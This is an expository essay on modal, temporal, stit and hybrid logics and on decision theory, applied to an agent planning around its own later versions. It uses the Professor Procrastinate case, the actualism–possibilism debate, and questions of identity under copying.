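# Modal and temporal logic for an agent that reasons about its own future versions

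## Logics of possibility and time, and what a version of an agent is

In logic and decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. Agents change between choices. They learn and forget, their preferences shift, and some programs can rewrite their own code. An agent making a plan therefore has to reason about a later version of itself, which may know more or want something else, and which will either carry out the plan or drop it. Modal and temporal logic offer a formal language for this reasoning, and decision theory offers rules for acting on it.

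A *version* is the agent as it is at a single decision point. A0 is the version that chooses first, A1 is the version that chooses next, and so on. A1 is a successor of A0, and A0 is a predecessor of A1.

Strictly speaking, modal logic studies reasoning with "it is necessary that" and "it is possible that". Logicians also use the name for a wider family, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists logics of belief, tense and obligation as members. These logics all use possible worlds but differ in what the worlds represent.

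### Possible worlds and accessibility

A possible world is a way things might be, specified in every detail. "Necessarily A", written □A and read "box A", means that A is true in every possible world. "Possibly A", written ◇A and read "diamond A", means that A is true in at least one.

The box usually covers only some of the possible worlds, and which ones it covers depends on what it stands for. The textbook *Logic 2* describes several cases. If the box stands for knowledge, it covers the worlds compatible with what the agent knows. If it stands for obligation, it covers the worlds that conform to the requirements in force. If it stands for historical necessity, it covers the worlds the agent could still bring about, so □A means that nothing the agent can do would make A false. The set also depends on the starting world, since an agent knows different things in different worlds. A world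 v is *accessible* from w if v is one of the worlds the box covers at w.

A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, makes this exact. It has three components: a set W of worlds, a relation R of accessibility between them, and a function V that fixes at which worlds each basic sentence is true. "And", "or" and "not" work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The two modal operators have these clauses:

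- □A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world v such that wRv.
- ◇A is true at w if and only if A is true at some world v such that wRv.

A model from *Logic 2* with only two worlds, w and v, shows how much the definition allows. World v is accessible from w, but w is not accessible from v, and neither world is accessible from itself. The sentence p is true at v and false at w. At w, □p is true because p is true at v, the only accessible world. No world is accessible from v, so ◇p is false there, while □A is true for every sentence A, including p and even contradictions. If □ is read as "the agent believes that", then at w the agent believes p, which is false there, and at v it believes every sentence.

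Axioms exclude such models, or decline to. Four of them matter here.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility | Reading for knowledge or belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | none | An agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B. |
| T | □A → A | every world is accessible from itself | Whatever an agent knows is true. |
| D | □A → ◇A | from every world, some world is accessible | An agent that believes A does not also believe not-A. |
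| 4 | □A → □□A | if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w | An agent that knows A knows that it knows A. |

T holds when accessibility is reflexive, because if □A is true at w, then A is true at every world accessible from w, including w itself. 4 holds when accessibility is transitive. Suppose □A is true at w, v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so A is true at u. Since u was any world accessible from v, □A is true at v, and since v was any world accessible from w, □□A is true at w.

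T suits knowledge but not belief, because people sometimes believe falsehoods. D requires only that beliefs be consistent, and it rules out the situation at v but allows the one at w.

K holds in every Kripke model, so if the box is read as "knows", someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows all its theorems, which is not true of real people. *Logic 2* suggests reading the operator as implicit knowledge, where an agent implicitly knows whatever follows from things it knows, whether or not it has noticed. This idealisation is a bigger problem than usual when the subject is a later version of an agent, because much of the difference between A0 and A1 may be that A1 has had time to work out consequences that A0 has not.

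Philosophers dispute axiom 4, which says that an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p. On one account, an agent knows p only if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that p is true at all nearby worlds, those sufficiently similar to its own. A world near a nearby world may not itself be nearby, so p can be true at all nearby worlds and false at a world near one of them. The agent can then know p without knowing that it knows p. On a rival account, an agent knows p, roughly, when conditions are normal and it is in a belief state that, under normal conditions, it would be in only if p were true. That account makes 4 valid. The axiom is convenient for an agent that reasons about its own reasoning, but it is an assumption.

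To describe more than one agent, logicians give each its own box and its own accessibility relation. □₀A can then mean that A0 knows A, □₁A that A1 knows A, and □₀□₁A that A0 knows that A1 knows it. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) sets out the languages and proof systems of this branch of modal logic, called epistemic logic.

### Times in place of worlds

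Around 1960 the logician Arthur Prior applied the modal approach to tense, a step from which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) recounts, the modern field grew. The worlds become moments of time, and accessibility becomes the relation "earlier than". Prior's four operators look in two directions:

- FA: A is true at some later time.
- GA: A is true at all later times.
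- PA: A is true at some earlier time.
- HA: A is true at all earlier times.

G and H behave like boxes, F and P like diamonds. When time comes in separate steps, as in most models of computation, another operator, X, is useful. XA means that A is true at the next step.

Let q stand for "the agent works on the review", and suppose q is true only on day 2 of a four-day timeline numbered 0 to 3. Then Fq is true on day 0, since day 2 is later than day 0. The formula GFq, "the work will always still lie ahead", is true on day 0 only if Fq is true on days 1, 2 and 3. Fq is true on day 1 but false on day 2, because the only later day is day 3, when q is false. So GFq is false on day 0.

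The same four days show which axioms carry over to G. K does, as in any Kripke model, and so does 4, because a day later than a later day is itself later. T fails on day 2, where G¬q is true because no work follows, but ¬q is false because the agent is working. D fails on day 3, which has no later day, but it would hold if time had no last moment. The principle A → GPA, which *Logic 2* includes among the axioms of the minimal logic of time, connects the two directions. It means that whatever is the case now will always have been the case, so a later version always has its predecessors' choices in its past, whether or not it remembers them.

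Logicians often use branching time to describe an agent that still has a choice to make. In branching time, a moment has one past and may have several futures, whereas in linear time it has only one future.

### What may count as a later version

The simplest future version of an agent is the same agent tomorrow, with a new date, a new situation and perhaps different inclinations. An agent that has studied or gathered evidence also has different beliefs. A program that has rewritten itself may differ in how it reasons or in its goals. An agent can also build a new agent from scratch and hand its work over, and the builder may continue to exist alongside its successor.

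In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue against separating questions of personal identity from the engineering of successor agents. An embedded agent has no standpoint outside its environment, and its future self is one more thing in that environment. They therefore see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The difference they do allow is one of degree, since an agent that builds a new one faces more directly the problem of giving it the right values, which is hard if the builder cannot write out exactly what it wants.

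One ethical objection is that an agent that predicts its own later conduct as it would predict a stranger's seems to disown something that is up to it. In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker grants this worry some force but does not think it settles the matter. He remarks that his own future self often lets him down, and that a person who tends to overeat does well to keep junk food out of the house, whatever he resolves today. The objection concerns responsibility, and a logic of versions can leave it open. The formal models represent all four cases as a line of choosers A0, A1, A2, and distinguish them by assumptions about what each chooser knows, wants and can prove.

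A version can ask three things about another: *What will it do? Can I rely on what it concludes? Is it better than I am?*

A0 needs some idea of what A1 will do whenever the value of A0's own act depends on what follows. A complete prediction is often impossible, and may be impossible in principle if A1 is more capable than A0. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but not each step, and trusts the later self to fill in the rest. They point out that classical decision theory has trouble describing this trust. The theory assumes, much as K does, that an agent already knows all logical consequences of what it knows. For such an agent, knowing that its later self will choose rationally amounts to knowing which choices it will make.

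A0 could easily rely on its successor A1's conclusions if they always amounted to knowledge, because if A0 knows that A1 knows A, then A0 also knows A, by T. But A0 usually knows only that A1 will have *concluded* A, and the logic does not guarantee that conclusions are true. Restricting both versions to accepting only what they can prove does not fully solve the problem, because Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about the soundness of its own proofs.

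The question "Is it better than I am?" has several meanings. A1 may know more than A0, be more skilled at reaching the same goals, or have goals that A0 would on reflection prefer to its own. In each case A0 must judge with its current abilities. Demski and Garrabrant list the need for a less capable agent to assess a more capable one among the hard parts of the problem.

### The review example

The story that moral philosophers call Professor Procrastinate raises these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman). Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known variation in 1986. In Baker's version, the Professor is invited to review a friend's new book, and his review would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. If he accepts, however, he will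 keep putting the review off and never write it, and no review at all is the worst outcome. Nothing prevents him from writing it, and Baker stresses that he suffers from a vice, not a compulsion.

Decision theory needs numerical values for the outcomes, which the philosophical literature only ranks. In the version that follows, A0 is the agent today and A1 is the same agent tomorrow. A0 first chooses between *decline* and *accept*. Choosing *decline* ends the tree with a value of 5 for A0. Choosing *accept* leads to a second fork, where A1 chooses whether to write the review. The outcome is worth 10 to A0 if A1 writes it and 0 if not. A1 can do either but prefers not to write.

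The numbers 10, 5 and 0 measure only how much A0 values the outcomes. A1 can still bring about two of these outcomes, and it prefers the one that A0 values less. If the two versions agreed, A0 could accept and A1 would write, so the problem would not arise.

A utility function assigns a number, called a *utility*, to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. If the agent is unsure which outcome an act will have, it also needs a probability, a number between 0 and 1, for each possible outcome. Utilities and probabilities are two of the components of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According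 to the theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the idea with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Let the chance of rain be 0.3. With the umbrella, suppose that a wet day is worth 6 to the walker and a dry day 8, since carrying it is a nuisance. Without it a wet day is worth 0 and a dry day 10. Then:

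- Take it: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4
- Leave it: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

The walker should take the umbrella, although the best outcome, a dry day with free hands, is possible only without it. If the chance of rain were 0.25, both acts would have a value of 7.5.

Unlike rain, the writing of the review depends on someone's preferences. If A0 assigns a probability p to A1 writing it, accepting has an expected utility of 10p and declining has 5, but the theory does not specify how A0 should determine p. A0 may derive p from A1's preferences, as in backward induction, which solves a decision tree from the last choice to the first. Or A0 may treat the writing as part of a plan it is choosing now, in which case it does not need p.

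## What the agent can do later and what it will do

Before A0 can assign a probability to writing the review, it needs to know which claim the probability is for. "I can write the review", "I will write it" and "it is settled that I will write it" mean different things. A0 can distinguish them using branching time but not linear time.

### Possible, future and settled

The moments of branching time form a tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it. Let m0 be the moment at which A0 accepts or declines the review, and m1 the later moment at which A1 chooses. There are three histories:

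- *declined*: A0 declines.
- *written*: A0 accepts and A1 writes the review.
- *unwritten*: A0 accepts and A1 does not write it.

Let q stand for "the agent writes the review". It is true only at the moment immediately after m1 on the history *written*.

Arthur Prior worked out two ways to evaluate "I will write" in such a tree. He named one after William of Ockham, who held that statements about an open future are already true or false. In the Ockhamist system, a sentence is true or false at a moment *on a history*:

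- FA is true at m on h if and only if A is true at some later moment on h.
- □A is true at m on h if and only if A is true at m on every history that passes through m.
- ◇A is true at m on h if and only if A is true at m on some history that passes through m.

The box now means "it is settled that", and the three claims about the review come apart:

| Claim | At m0 | At m1 | After declining |
|---|---|---|---|
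| ◇Fq, "possibly I will write" | true | true | false |
| Fq, "I will write" | true on *written*, false on the other two histories | true on *written*, false on *unwritten* | false |
| □Fq, "it is settled that I will write" | false | false | false |

By accepting, A0 removes *declined* from the histories that are still open. It does not settle anything about the writing.

Prior's other system is named after C. S. Peirce, who thought the future consisted only of possibilities and necessities. In this system, FA is true at m if and only if *every* history through m contains a later moment at which A is true. The Peircean "I will write" is therefore equivalent to the Ockhamist □Fq, and it is false at m0. "I will never write" is also false at m0, because the history *written* passes through it. The Peircean system cannot express a plain prediction, one that may turn out right even though things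 could have gone otherwise.

The difference between the Ockhamist and Peircean systems matters when a later version of the agent looks back. The formula A → HFA means that whatever is true now was always going to be true. It is valid in the Ockhamist system but not in the Peircean one. Suppose a friend says at m0 that the Professor will write the review, and he does. The Ockhamist can count the remark as true when the friend made it, while the Peircean holds that it was false at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior favoured the Peircean system, but the Ockhamist one has had much more influence.

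The Ockhamist system has its own difficulty, which Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, describes as the assertion problem. When someone says "I will write", the occasion fixes the moment of speaking but doesn't single out one of the many histories that pass through that moment. Some logicians mark one history as the actual one, the "thin red line". Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green objected that this amounts to denying that the future is open. Belnap proposed instead to assess the assertion from a later moment, when the matter is settled.

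A0 cannot wait that long, because it has to choose at m0. A marked history may not help either. If the marked history is *declined*, it never reaches m1, so it contains no information about what A1 would do there. A0 needs the conditional "if I accepted, I would not write". The tree alone contains both continuations at m1 and marks neither. For the conditional to be true or false, the model must also mark one of them, even if the agent never reaches m1.

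### What A0 sees to

Tense operators describe what happens but not who brings it about. Logicians of agency therefore add an operator for "the agent sees to it that", or *stit* for short. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) defines it on branching time. At each moment, an agent's choice set divides the histories through that moment into cells that do not overlap. The agent chooses one cell, and other agents, chance, or later choices determine which history within it comes about.

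Two histories are *undivided* at a moment if both pass through it and share some later moment. Belnap requires that no choice separate histories that are undivided when the agent makes it, and this condition is decisive for versions. Müller's slogan for it is "no choice before its time".

On the review tree, *written* and *unwritten* both pass through m1, so they are undivided at m0. A0 therefore has two cells to choose from. Declining selects the cell that contains only *declined*, and accepting selects the cell that contains *written* and *unwritten*. At m1, A1 can choose between *written* and *unwritten*.

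The simplest stit operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas, has the following clause for any sentence B:

- [A0]B is true at m on h if and only if B is true at m on every history in the cell that contains h.

Suppose A0 accepts and A1 writes. To find out whether A0 saw to it that the agent would write, we evaluate [A0]Fq at m0 on *written*. The cell that contains *written* also contains *unwritten*, where Fq is false. So [A0]Fq is false on *written*, even though the review appears on that history.

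A0 can prevent the review. If it declines, [A0]G¬q is true, since the only history in that cell contains no writing. If it accepts, the most it sees to is that its successor will have the choice. In symbols, this is [A0]X◇[A1]Fq, which means that A0 sees to it that, at the next step, A1 can see to it that the agent writes.

The Chellas operator has the odd consequence that every agent sees to everything already settled, including the truths of arithmetic. The *deliberative* stit operator avoids this by also requiring that B not be settled. Müller points out that this operator also gives a neat analysis of refraining as seeing to it that one does not see to something. When A1 leaves the review unwritten, it refrains from writing in this sense, because it had a choice that would have guaranteed the writing. A0 did not refrain, because none of its choices guaranteed the writing, so it was settled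 at m0 that A0 would not see to it.

Under Belnap's own operator, the *achievement* stit, an agent has seen to B if one of its earlier choices guaranteed that B holds now, and B might have failed without that choice. If the review exists in the end, the choice that meets both conditions is the one at m1.

Even with help from others, A0 cannot guarantee the review today, at least on this tree. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) shows why. It combines stit with the operators G and H, and it states the condition on undivided histories for all agents acting together. If two histories pass through the same later moment, even everyone's joint choice at the present moment does not separate them. To secure the review today, A0 would need a different tree, for instance one in which it can sign a contract that takes away A1's option of not writing.

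Stit theory treats A0 and A1 as one agent at two moments. Belnap postulates that agents neither split nor fuse. His framework therefore suits a person who puts off a review, but it does not directly cover a program that builds a successor and keeps running beside it. For that case, the model must include two agents from the start.

### A strategy that binds nobody

Computer scientists check the behaviour of programs using CTL (computation tree logic), a variant of Prior's Peircean system, and CTL*, a variant of his Ockhamist system. CTL can express less than CTL*, but the time needed to check whether a finite model satisfies a CTL formula grows only linearly with the size of the model and of the formula.

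Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which replaces "on every history" and "on some history" with claims about what agents can achieve. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent an action for each situation in which it may have to choose. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq is true at a moment if and only if agent a has a strategy such that, on every history compatible with it, q is true at some later moment.

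Let a be the agent that is A0 at m0 and A1 at m1. The strategy "accept at m0, write at m1" is compatible with only one history, *written*. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq is true at m0, although [A0]Fq is false, because the stit operator covers only the choice made at one moment, while the ATL operator covers every choice the agent will ever make. Nobody else makes a choice in this tree, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq is true exactly when ◇Fq is. If the friend could withdraw the book at any time, ◇Fq might be true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq false.

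The result also depends on counting A0 and A1 as one agent. If they are two agents, A0 has no strategy that ensures the review is written, because A1 may not write it. A1 has no such strategy at m0 either, because A0 may decline. Only the two together have one, so ⟨⟨A0, A1⟩⟩Fq is true. Saying that the Professor "can" write the review therefore assumes that his versions act as a team.

Even for a single agent, nothing in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fq binds the later version to the strategy. A formula of ATL*, the more expressive form of the logic, makes this visible:

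⟨⟨a⟩⟩(Fq ∧ X⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬q)

The formula means that the agent has a strategy that leads to writing and that, one step into this strategy, it has a strategy for never writing. The formula is true at m0. When we evaluate the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ at m1, we consider all of the agent's strategies again, whether or not they agree with "accept, then write".

The logic that Thomas Brihaye and colleagues proposed repairs this problem with *strategy contexts*, which record the strategies that agents have already adopted. We evaluate each formula relative to a context, and a strategy stays in force until a later operator replaces or cancels it. At m1, the agent writes on every history compatible with the context "accept, then write", whereas □Fq is false there without the context. If A0 and A1 are two agents, contexts also let us state what A0 can do given what A1 would do. A0 can bring about the review by accepting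 in the context "A1 writes if it gets the chance", but not in the context "A1 does not write".

Ju and Grilletti (2018), in *A Dynamic Solution to the Puzzle of Sea Battle*, reach a similar result by removing branches from the tree. In their logic, deciding to make a sentence true removes every future state from which that sentence could no longer come true. If A0 decides to accept and write, the states after declining and after not writing disappear, and writing becomes necessary *relative to the decision*. Writing is still not necessary in the absolute sense, because the agent can still do what it decided against, which they note involves changing its mind.

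A0's plan can fail if A1, its later version, changes its mind. Strategy contexts and pruned trees represent a plan that is in force, so they can be used to reason about what follows if the agent keeps to it, but they don't give A1 a motive to do so.

### What A0 ought to do

Moral philosophers disagree about whether A0 ought to accept. They mostly agree about what the Professor can do but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they dispute which of those things count as options when deciding what he ought to do.

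*Possibilists* hold that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if the act belongs to the best series of acts that it can perform over the rest of its life. The best series here is to accept and then write, so on this view A0 ought to accept. *Actualists* hold that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if doing so would lead to a better outcome than doing anything else would. If A0 accepted, A1 would not write, and the outcome would be worth 0. Declining is worth 5, so on this view A0 ought to decline.

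The best argument for actualism is that acting on the possibilist's obligation leads to the worst outcome. Even if someone were to die because the agent accepted and then did not write, the possibilist would still say that A0 ought to accept, as long as writing was possible and best. The philosopher Christopher Woodard adds a case about prudence. Smith would be best off buying a plane ticket and boarding the plane, but she is afraid of flying and would not board if she bought one. It is hard to believe that she should still buy the ticket.

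Possibilists reply that A0 has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline *given* that it would not write. This removes the apparent contradiction, but only the conditional obligation helps an A0 that knows its own habits decide what to do today.

Possibilists give a similar answer to the objection that a good friend would advise the Professor to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If the child ought to turn right, one should tell him to turn left. On this view, good advice is advice that has good effects, and it may be false. The comparison is weaker when A0 advises itself, since it cannot easily give itself advice that it believes to be false.

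One advantage of possibilism is that it does not excuse agents from duties because of their own vices. Actualism appears to let agents off too easily, since it implies that the Professor has no duty to accept because he would freely fail to do the work. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, argues that obligations depend on what the agent controls, and the Professor controls each step towards the review when its time comes.

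Possibilism also fits an attractive principle of deontic logic, the logic of obligation: if an agent ought to do both A and B, then it ought to do A and it ought to do B. Simple versions of actualism conflict with this principle. They imply that A0 ought to accept and write, because accepting *and* writing would have a better outcome than declining. But they also imply that A0 ought to decline, because accepting would have a worse outcome than declining, and A0 cannot meet both obligations. Holly Smith, who wrote the original story, formulated her version of actualism to avoid this result.

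Smith's work also suggested a middle course. She first counted an agent as able to perform a later act if it can take each step towards the act when the time comes. This is close to having a strategy in ATL. She later thought this notion useless for guiding action, because there may be nothing the agent can intend now that would lead to the act. On her revised account, an agent is able now to perform a later act if and only if it would perform the act if it now wanted to.

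Douglas Portmore's *securitism* builds on a notion of this kind. It holds, roughly, that the agent should follow the best course among those it can secure by its present attitudes. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes the view as a new species of actualism, but securitism's verdict on the review also depends on whether A0 could form a resolution today that would get A1 to write. If so, A0 ought to form it and accept. If not, A0 ought to decline. This seems to me the most useful advice for a planner, but it faces a version of the objection to actualism, because an agent whose vice its resolutions cannot overcome has fewer duties than one whose vice is mild.

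*Hybridism* accepts two kinds of "ought". The possibilist "ought" determines which acts are wrong. The other, which Timmerman calls the practical "ought", takes the agent's later failings into account and can direct it to do something wrong now to prevent something worse. On this view, A0 should decline in the practical sense, even though declining is wrong. Critics of possibilism get the verdict they want about action, but A0 has to accept that following the right guide to action sometimes means acting wrongly.

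As usually stated, all of these views assume a fact about what A1 would do, which an unmarked tree does not contain. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that free action requires an open future. If probabilities replace the missing fact and A0 weighs outcomes by them, A0 should accept when the chance that A1 will write is above one half.

John Horty brought the dispute into stit logic by assigning values to histories. In *Agency and obligation*, he separates what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case. His best-known illustration is a gambler who can keep 5 dollars or bet them and end up with either 10 or nothing. The best history is one in which he bets and wins, so it ought to be that he bets, but it does not follow that he ought to bet. A0 faces the same payoffs, except that the result of accepting depends on A1 rather than on chance. Accepting may lead to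 10 or to 0, and declining leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other. If an obligation requires dominance, A0 has no obligation at m0 to accept or to decline.

*Strategic Oughts* (Horty 2001) extends the analysis to longer periods by comparing strategies, defined as functions from moments to the actions available at them. On the review tree, "accept, then write" guarantees 10 and beats every other strategy, as the possibilist holds. If we exclude that strategy because A1 would not carry it out, declining is best, as the actualist holds. The logic shows that the two disagree about which strategies to compare, but the definition of dominance does not resolve that disagreement.

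### Whether A0 may predict A1

Actualists need A0 to predict its own later conduct. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. One reason is that if A0 is already certain that it will decline, accepting is no longer a serious possibility for it, so it has nothing left to deliberate about.

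Another reason is that an agent's bets on its own choices do not measure its beliefs about them. On a common account, an agent's probability for an event is the share of a prize that it would pay for a ticket that wins if the event occurs. Suppose A0 is sure that A1 would not write, so that accepting is worth 0 to it and declining 5. A ticket that pays 1 if A0 accepts is worthless to A0, which will decline anyway. If the ticket pays 20, A0 does best to buy it and accept, as long as the price is below 15. The share of the prize that A0 would pay has risen from 0 to 0.75 because the larger prize makes accepting the better option. Levi and others add that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own choices anyway, since it compares its options by what would follow from each, however likely it is to choose them.

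Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments from betting and from idleness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce replied in the same year that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He also argued that beliefs about one's own decisions help explain how decisions cause acts, and that such beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that it is rational to assign probabilities to one's options while deliberating.

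The replies are convincing about bets. The ticket example shows that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's opinion about its own choice, but the agent can have an opinion even if there is no good way to measure it. The argument from certainty is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to an agent that is certain what it will choose, and an A0 that thinks it will probably decline can still consider accepting.

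Even if Levi is right, his claim covers only the acts an agent is choosing among now. At m0, A0 is choosing between accepting and declining, and no choice it can make there separates *written* from *unwritten*. So A0 may predict what A1 will do, much as it would predict another person's act. Bets also work better for later acts than for present ones. A ticket on A1's writing measures A0's confidence reasonably well if the prize is too small to change A1's mind.

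Levi's claim applies to the later act if A0 treats "accept and write" as a single option. A0 is then deliberating about the writing too, so by Levi's standard it can have no probability p for writing. An agent that accepts the claim must therefore decide, for each later act, whether it is choosing that act or predicting it. A1 also cannot simply adopt A0's prediction, because once m1 arrives, "I am a procrastinator, so I will not write" is a prediction about the act A1 is deliberating about.

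## Referring to earlier and later versions, and comparing them

Whether the Professor has a strategy for getting the review written depends on whether A0 and A1 count as one agent or two. Logic allows either, and the choice affects how a sentence can refer to an earlier or later version.

### One agent at many times, or many agents

The one-agent model has a single name, a, which is *rigid*, meaning that it refers to the same individual at every time. The predicates true of a can change over time. For example, if W(x) means "x is writing", and W(a) is false today but true tomorrow, then FW(a) is true today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rigid names make identity permanent, so if a and b are the same individual now, they always were and always will be.

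The many-agent model gives every version its own name and connects versions by a relation Succ(x, y), meaning "y is an immediate successor of x". A0 and A1 are as distinct as two people, so we need no tense operators to state that A0 wants the review written and A1 does not.

The one-agent model suits promises and responsibility, because "I accepted, so I owe the review" refers to one individual throughout. In the many-agent model, A1 has promised nothing, so it inherits a duty from A0 only if we add an assumption about which duties pass along Succ. The many-agent model is better at describing versions that disagree, and much better at describing copies.

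Suppose a program A0 copies itself, and at the next step B1 runs on machine 1 and C1 on machine 2, both with A0's memories and goals. B1 and C1 cannot both be A0. If they were, B1 would be C1, because identity is symmetric and transitive, but identical things share all their properties, and only B1 runs on machine 1. One could reply that only B1 is A0, perhaps because it stayed on the old hardware. But if both programs run on new hardware, there is no reason to choose one over the other. One could also hold that A0 ceased to exist when it copied itself. Then A0 would have survived a move to one new machine but not to two, even though each move went equally well.

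Merging causes the same problem in reverse. If B1 and C1 later pool their memories into one program, D2, and D2 is identical to both, then B1 and C1 were always the same program.

Succ avoids these contradictions because A0 can have two distinct successors. Succ is neither symmetric nor transitive. A chain of Succ steps gives a second relation, "descends from", which is transitive and behaves much like "later than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines two conditions on the order of time that also apply to descent. Forward linearity requires that if x and y both come after z, then x and y are identical or one comes after the other. Copying breaks this condition. Merging breaks backward linearity, which requires the same of any x and y that both come before z.

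The tree of histories also breaks forward linearity, but for a different reason. *Written* and *unwritten* are alternatives, so at most one happens, whereas B1 and C1 both exist. A model of an agent that both makes choices and copies itself needs both kinds of branching and has to distinguish them.

A compromise is to treat an agent as a function that picks out a version at each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic by Belnap and Müller in which each term has both such a function and an ordinary referent, and identity at a time depends only on what the terms refer to at that time. If A0 is copied, this approach gives two functions, b and c. Both pick out A0 at time 0, but at time 1 b picks out B1 and c picks out C1. So "b = c" is true at time 0 and false at time 1, without contradiction. The drawback is that two agents were present before the copying, and it was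 unclear which of them A0 meant by "I".

### "Everything I now cannot do"

In the one-agent model, a sentence about two versions is about one individual at two times. Such sentences are hard to express with plain tense operators, because F moves the evaluation to a later time and the starting time is lost.

Take the thought "some day I will be able to do everything I now cannot". Let C(x) mean "the agent can do x", where x ranges over a fixed list of tasks. There are two obvious translations:

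- F∀x(¬C(x) → C(x))
- ∀x(¬C(x) → FC(x))

Two short histories show that neither is right. In both, the tasks are driving, swimming and cooking, and A0 can only drive.

| History | A1 can | A2 can | The thought | F∀x(¬C(x) → C(x)) | ∀x(¬C(x) → FC(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | swim, cook | swim, cook | true | false | true |
| Taking turns | drive, swim | drive, cook | false | false | true |

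When F comes first, both occurrences of C concern the later time. "If the agent cannot do x, it can do x" then amounts to "the agent can do x", so the formula means that some day the agent will be able to do everything, including drive, which is too strong. When the quantifier comes first, ¬C(x) concerns the present, but the formula is too weak because it allows a different day for each task. A correct formula must pick one later day for all the tasks and still refer to the present within the scope of F.

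Hans Kamp supplied such an operator around 1970. Stojnić and Altshuler (2021), in *Formal properties of now revisited*, repeat the pair of sentences that motivated it: "I learned last week that there would now be an earthquake", and the same sentence without "now". Without "now", the sentence can be true if the earthquake struck three days ago. With it, the earthquake has to be happening at the time of speaking, although "now" stands inside a clause about last week. Kamp therefore evaluated sentences relative to two times, the time of speaking s and a time t that the tense operators can shift:

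- NA is true at t, relative to s, if and only if A is true at s, relative to s.
- FA is true at t, relative to s, if and only if A is true at some time later than t, relative to s.

The thought becomes F∀x(N¬C(x) → C(x)). In the forgetting history, swimming and cooking are the only tasks A0 cannot do, and A1 can do both, so the formula is true. In the history of taking turns, A1 cannot cook and A2 cannot swim, so the formula is false.

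N does not capture everything about the English word "now". Stojnić and Altshuler report that "now" occurs most often with the past tense, as in "The room was empty now", where it does not refer to the time of speaking. On their account, "now" refers to the state that results from whichever event is most prominent in the conversation. This matters less for a planner, which can stipulate that N refers to the time of its planning.

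The more serious limitation is that N returns to only one time. Suppose A0 expects that *every* later version will some day be able to do everything that the later version itself cannot do. Putting G in front of the formula does not express this, because N still returns to A0's time. Kocurek, in *The Problem of Cross-World Predication*, finds the same pattern with possibility instead of time. An operator for "actually" helps with "the rich could have all been poor", but it goes back one world too far in "necessarily, the rich could have all been poor". Another operator can reset the stored time to the current one, so that N means "then", but this loses the original present. Kocurek treats this as a memory problem and solves it with hybrid logic.

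*Hybrid logic* adds names for times to tense logic. It has three devices:

- A *nominal* i is a sentence that is true at exactly one time, so it works as a name for that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* gives the example "It is five o'clock 15 November 2021".
- @ᵢA, "at i, A", is true at any time if and only if A is true at the time that i names.
- ↓s.A is true at t if and only if A is true at t when s names t. The arrow, called the *binder*, stores the current time under the name s.

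Prior had nominals and the "at" operator (@) in the 1960s. The binder (↓) came much later. Goranko (1996) studied languages with such a device for referring back to an earlier point in a formula, in *Hierarchies of Modal and Temporal Logics with Reference Pointers*. Kocurek compares the names to memory slots, where ↓ saves a time and @ loads it.

The original thought can now be written as ↓s.F∀x(@ₛ¬C(x) → C(x)). The expectation about every later version is G↓s.F∀x(@ₛ¬C(x) → C(x)), where G moves to a later time *before* the binder stores that time. With two slots, a formula can store both the original present and the later time. For example, ↓r.G↓s.F∀x((@ᵣ¬C(x) ∧ @ₛ¬C(x)) → C(x)) means that every later version will some day be able to do whatever neither it nor A0 could do.

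The names can also describe time itself. @ᵢj means that i and j name the same time, and @ᵢG¬i means that the time i never comes round again, which no formula of plain tense logic can express. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that hybrid temporal logics with the binder are usually undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid.

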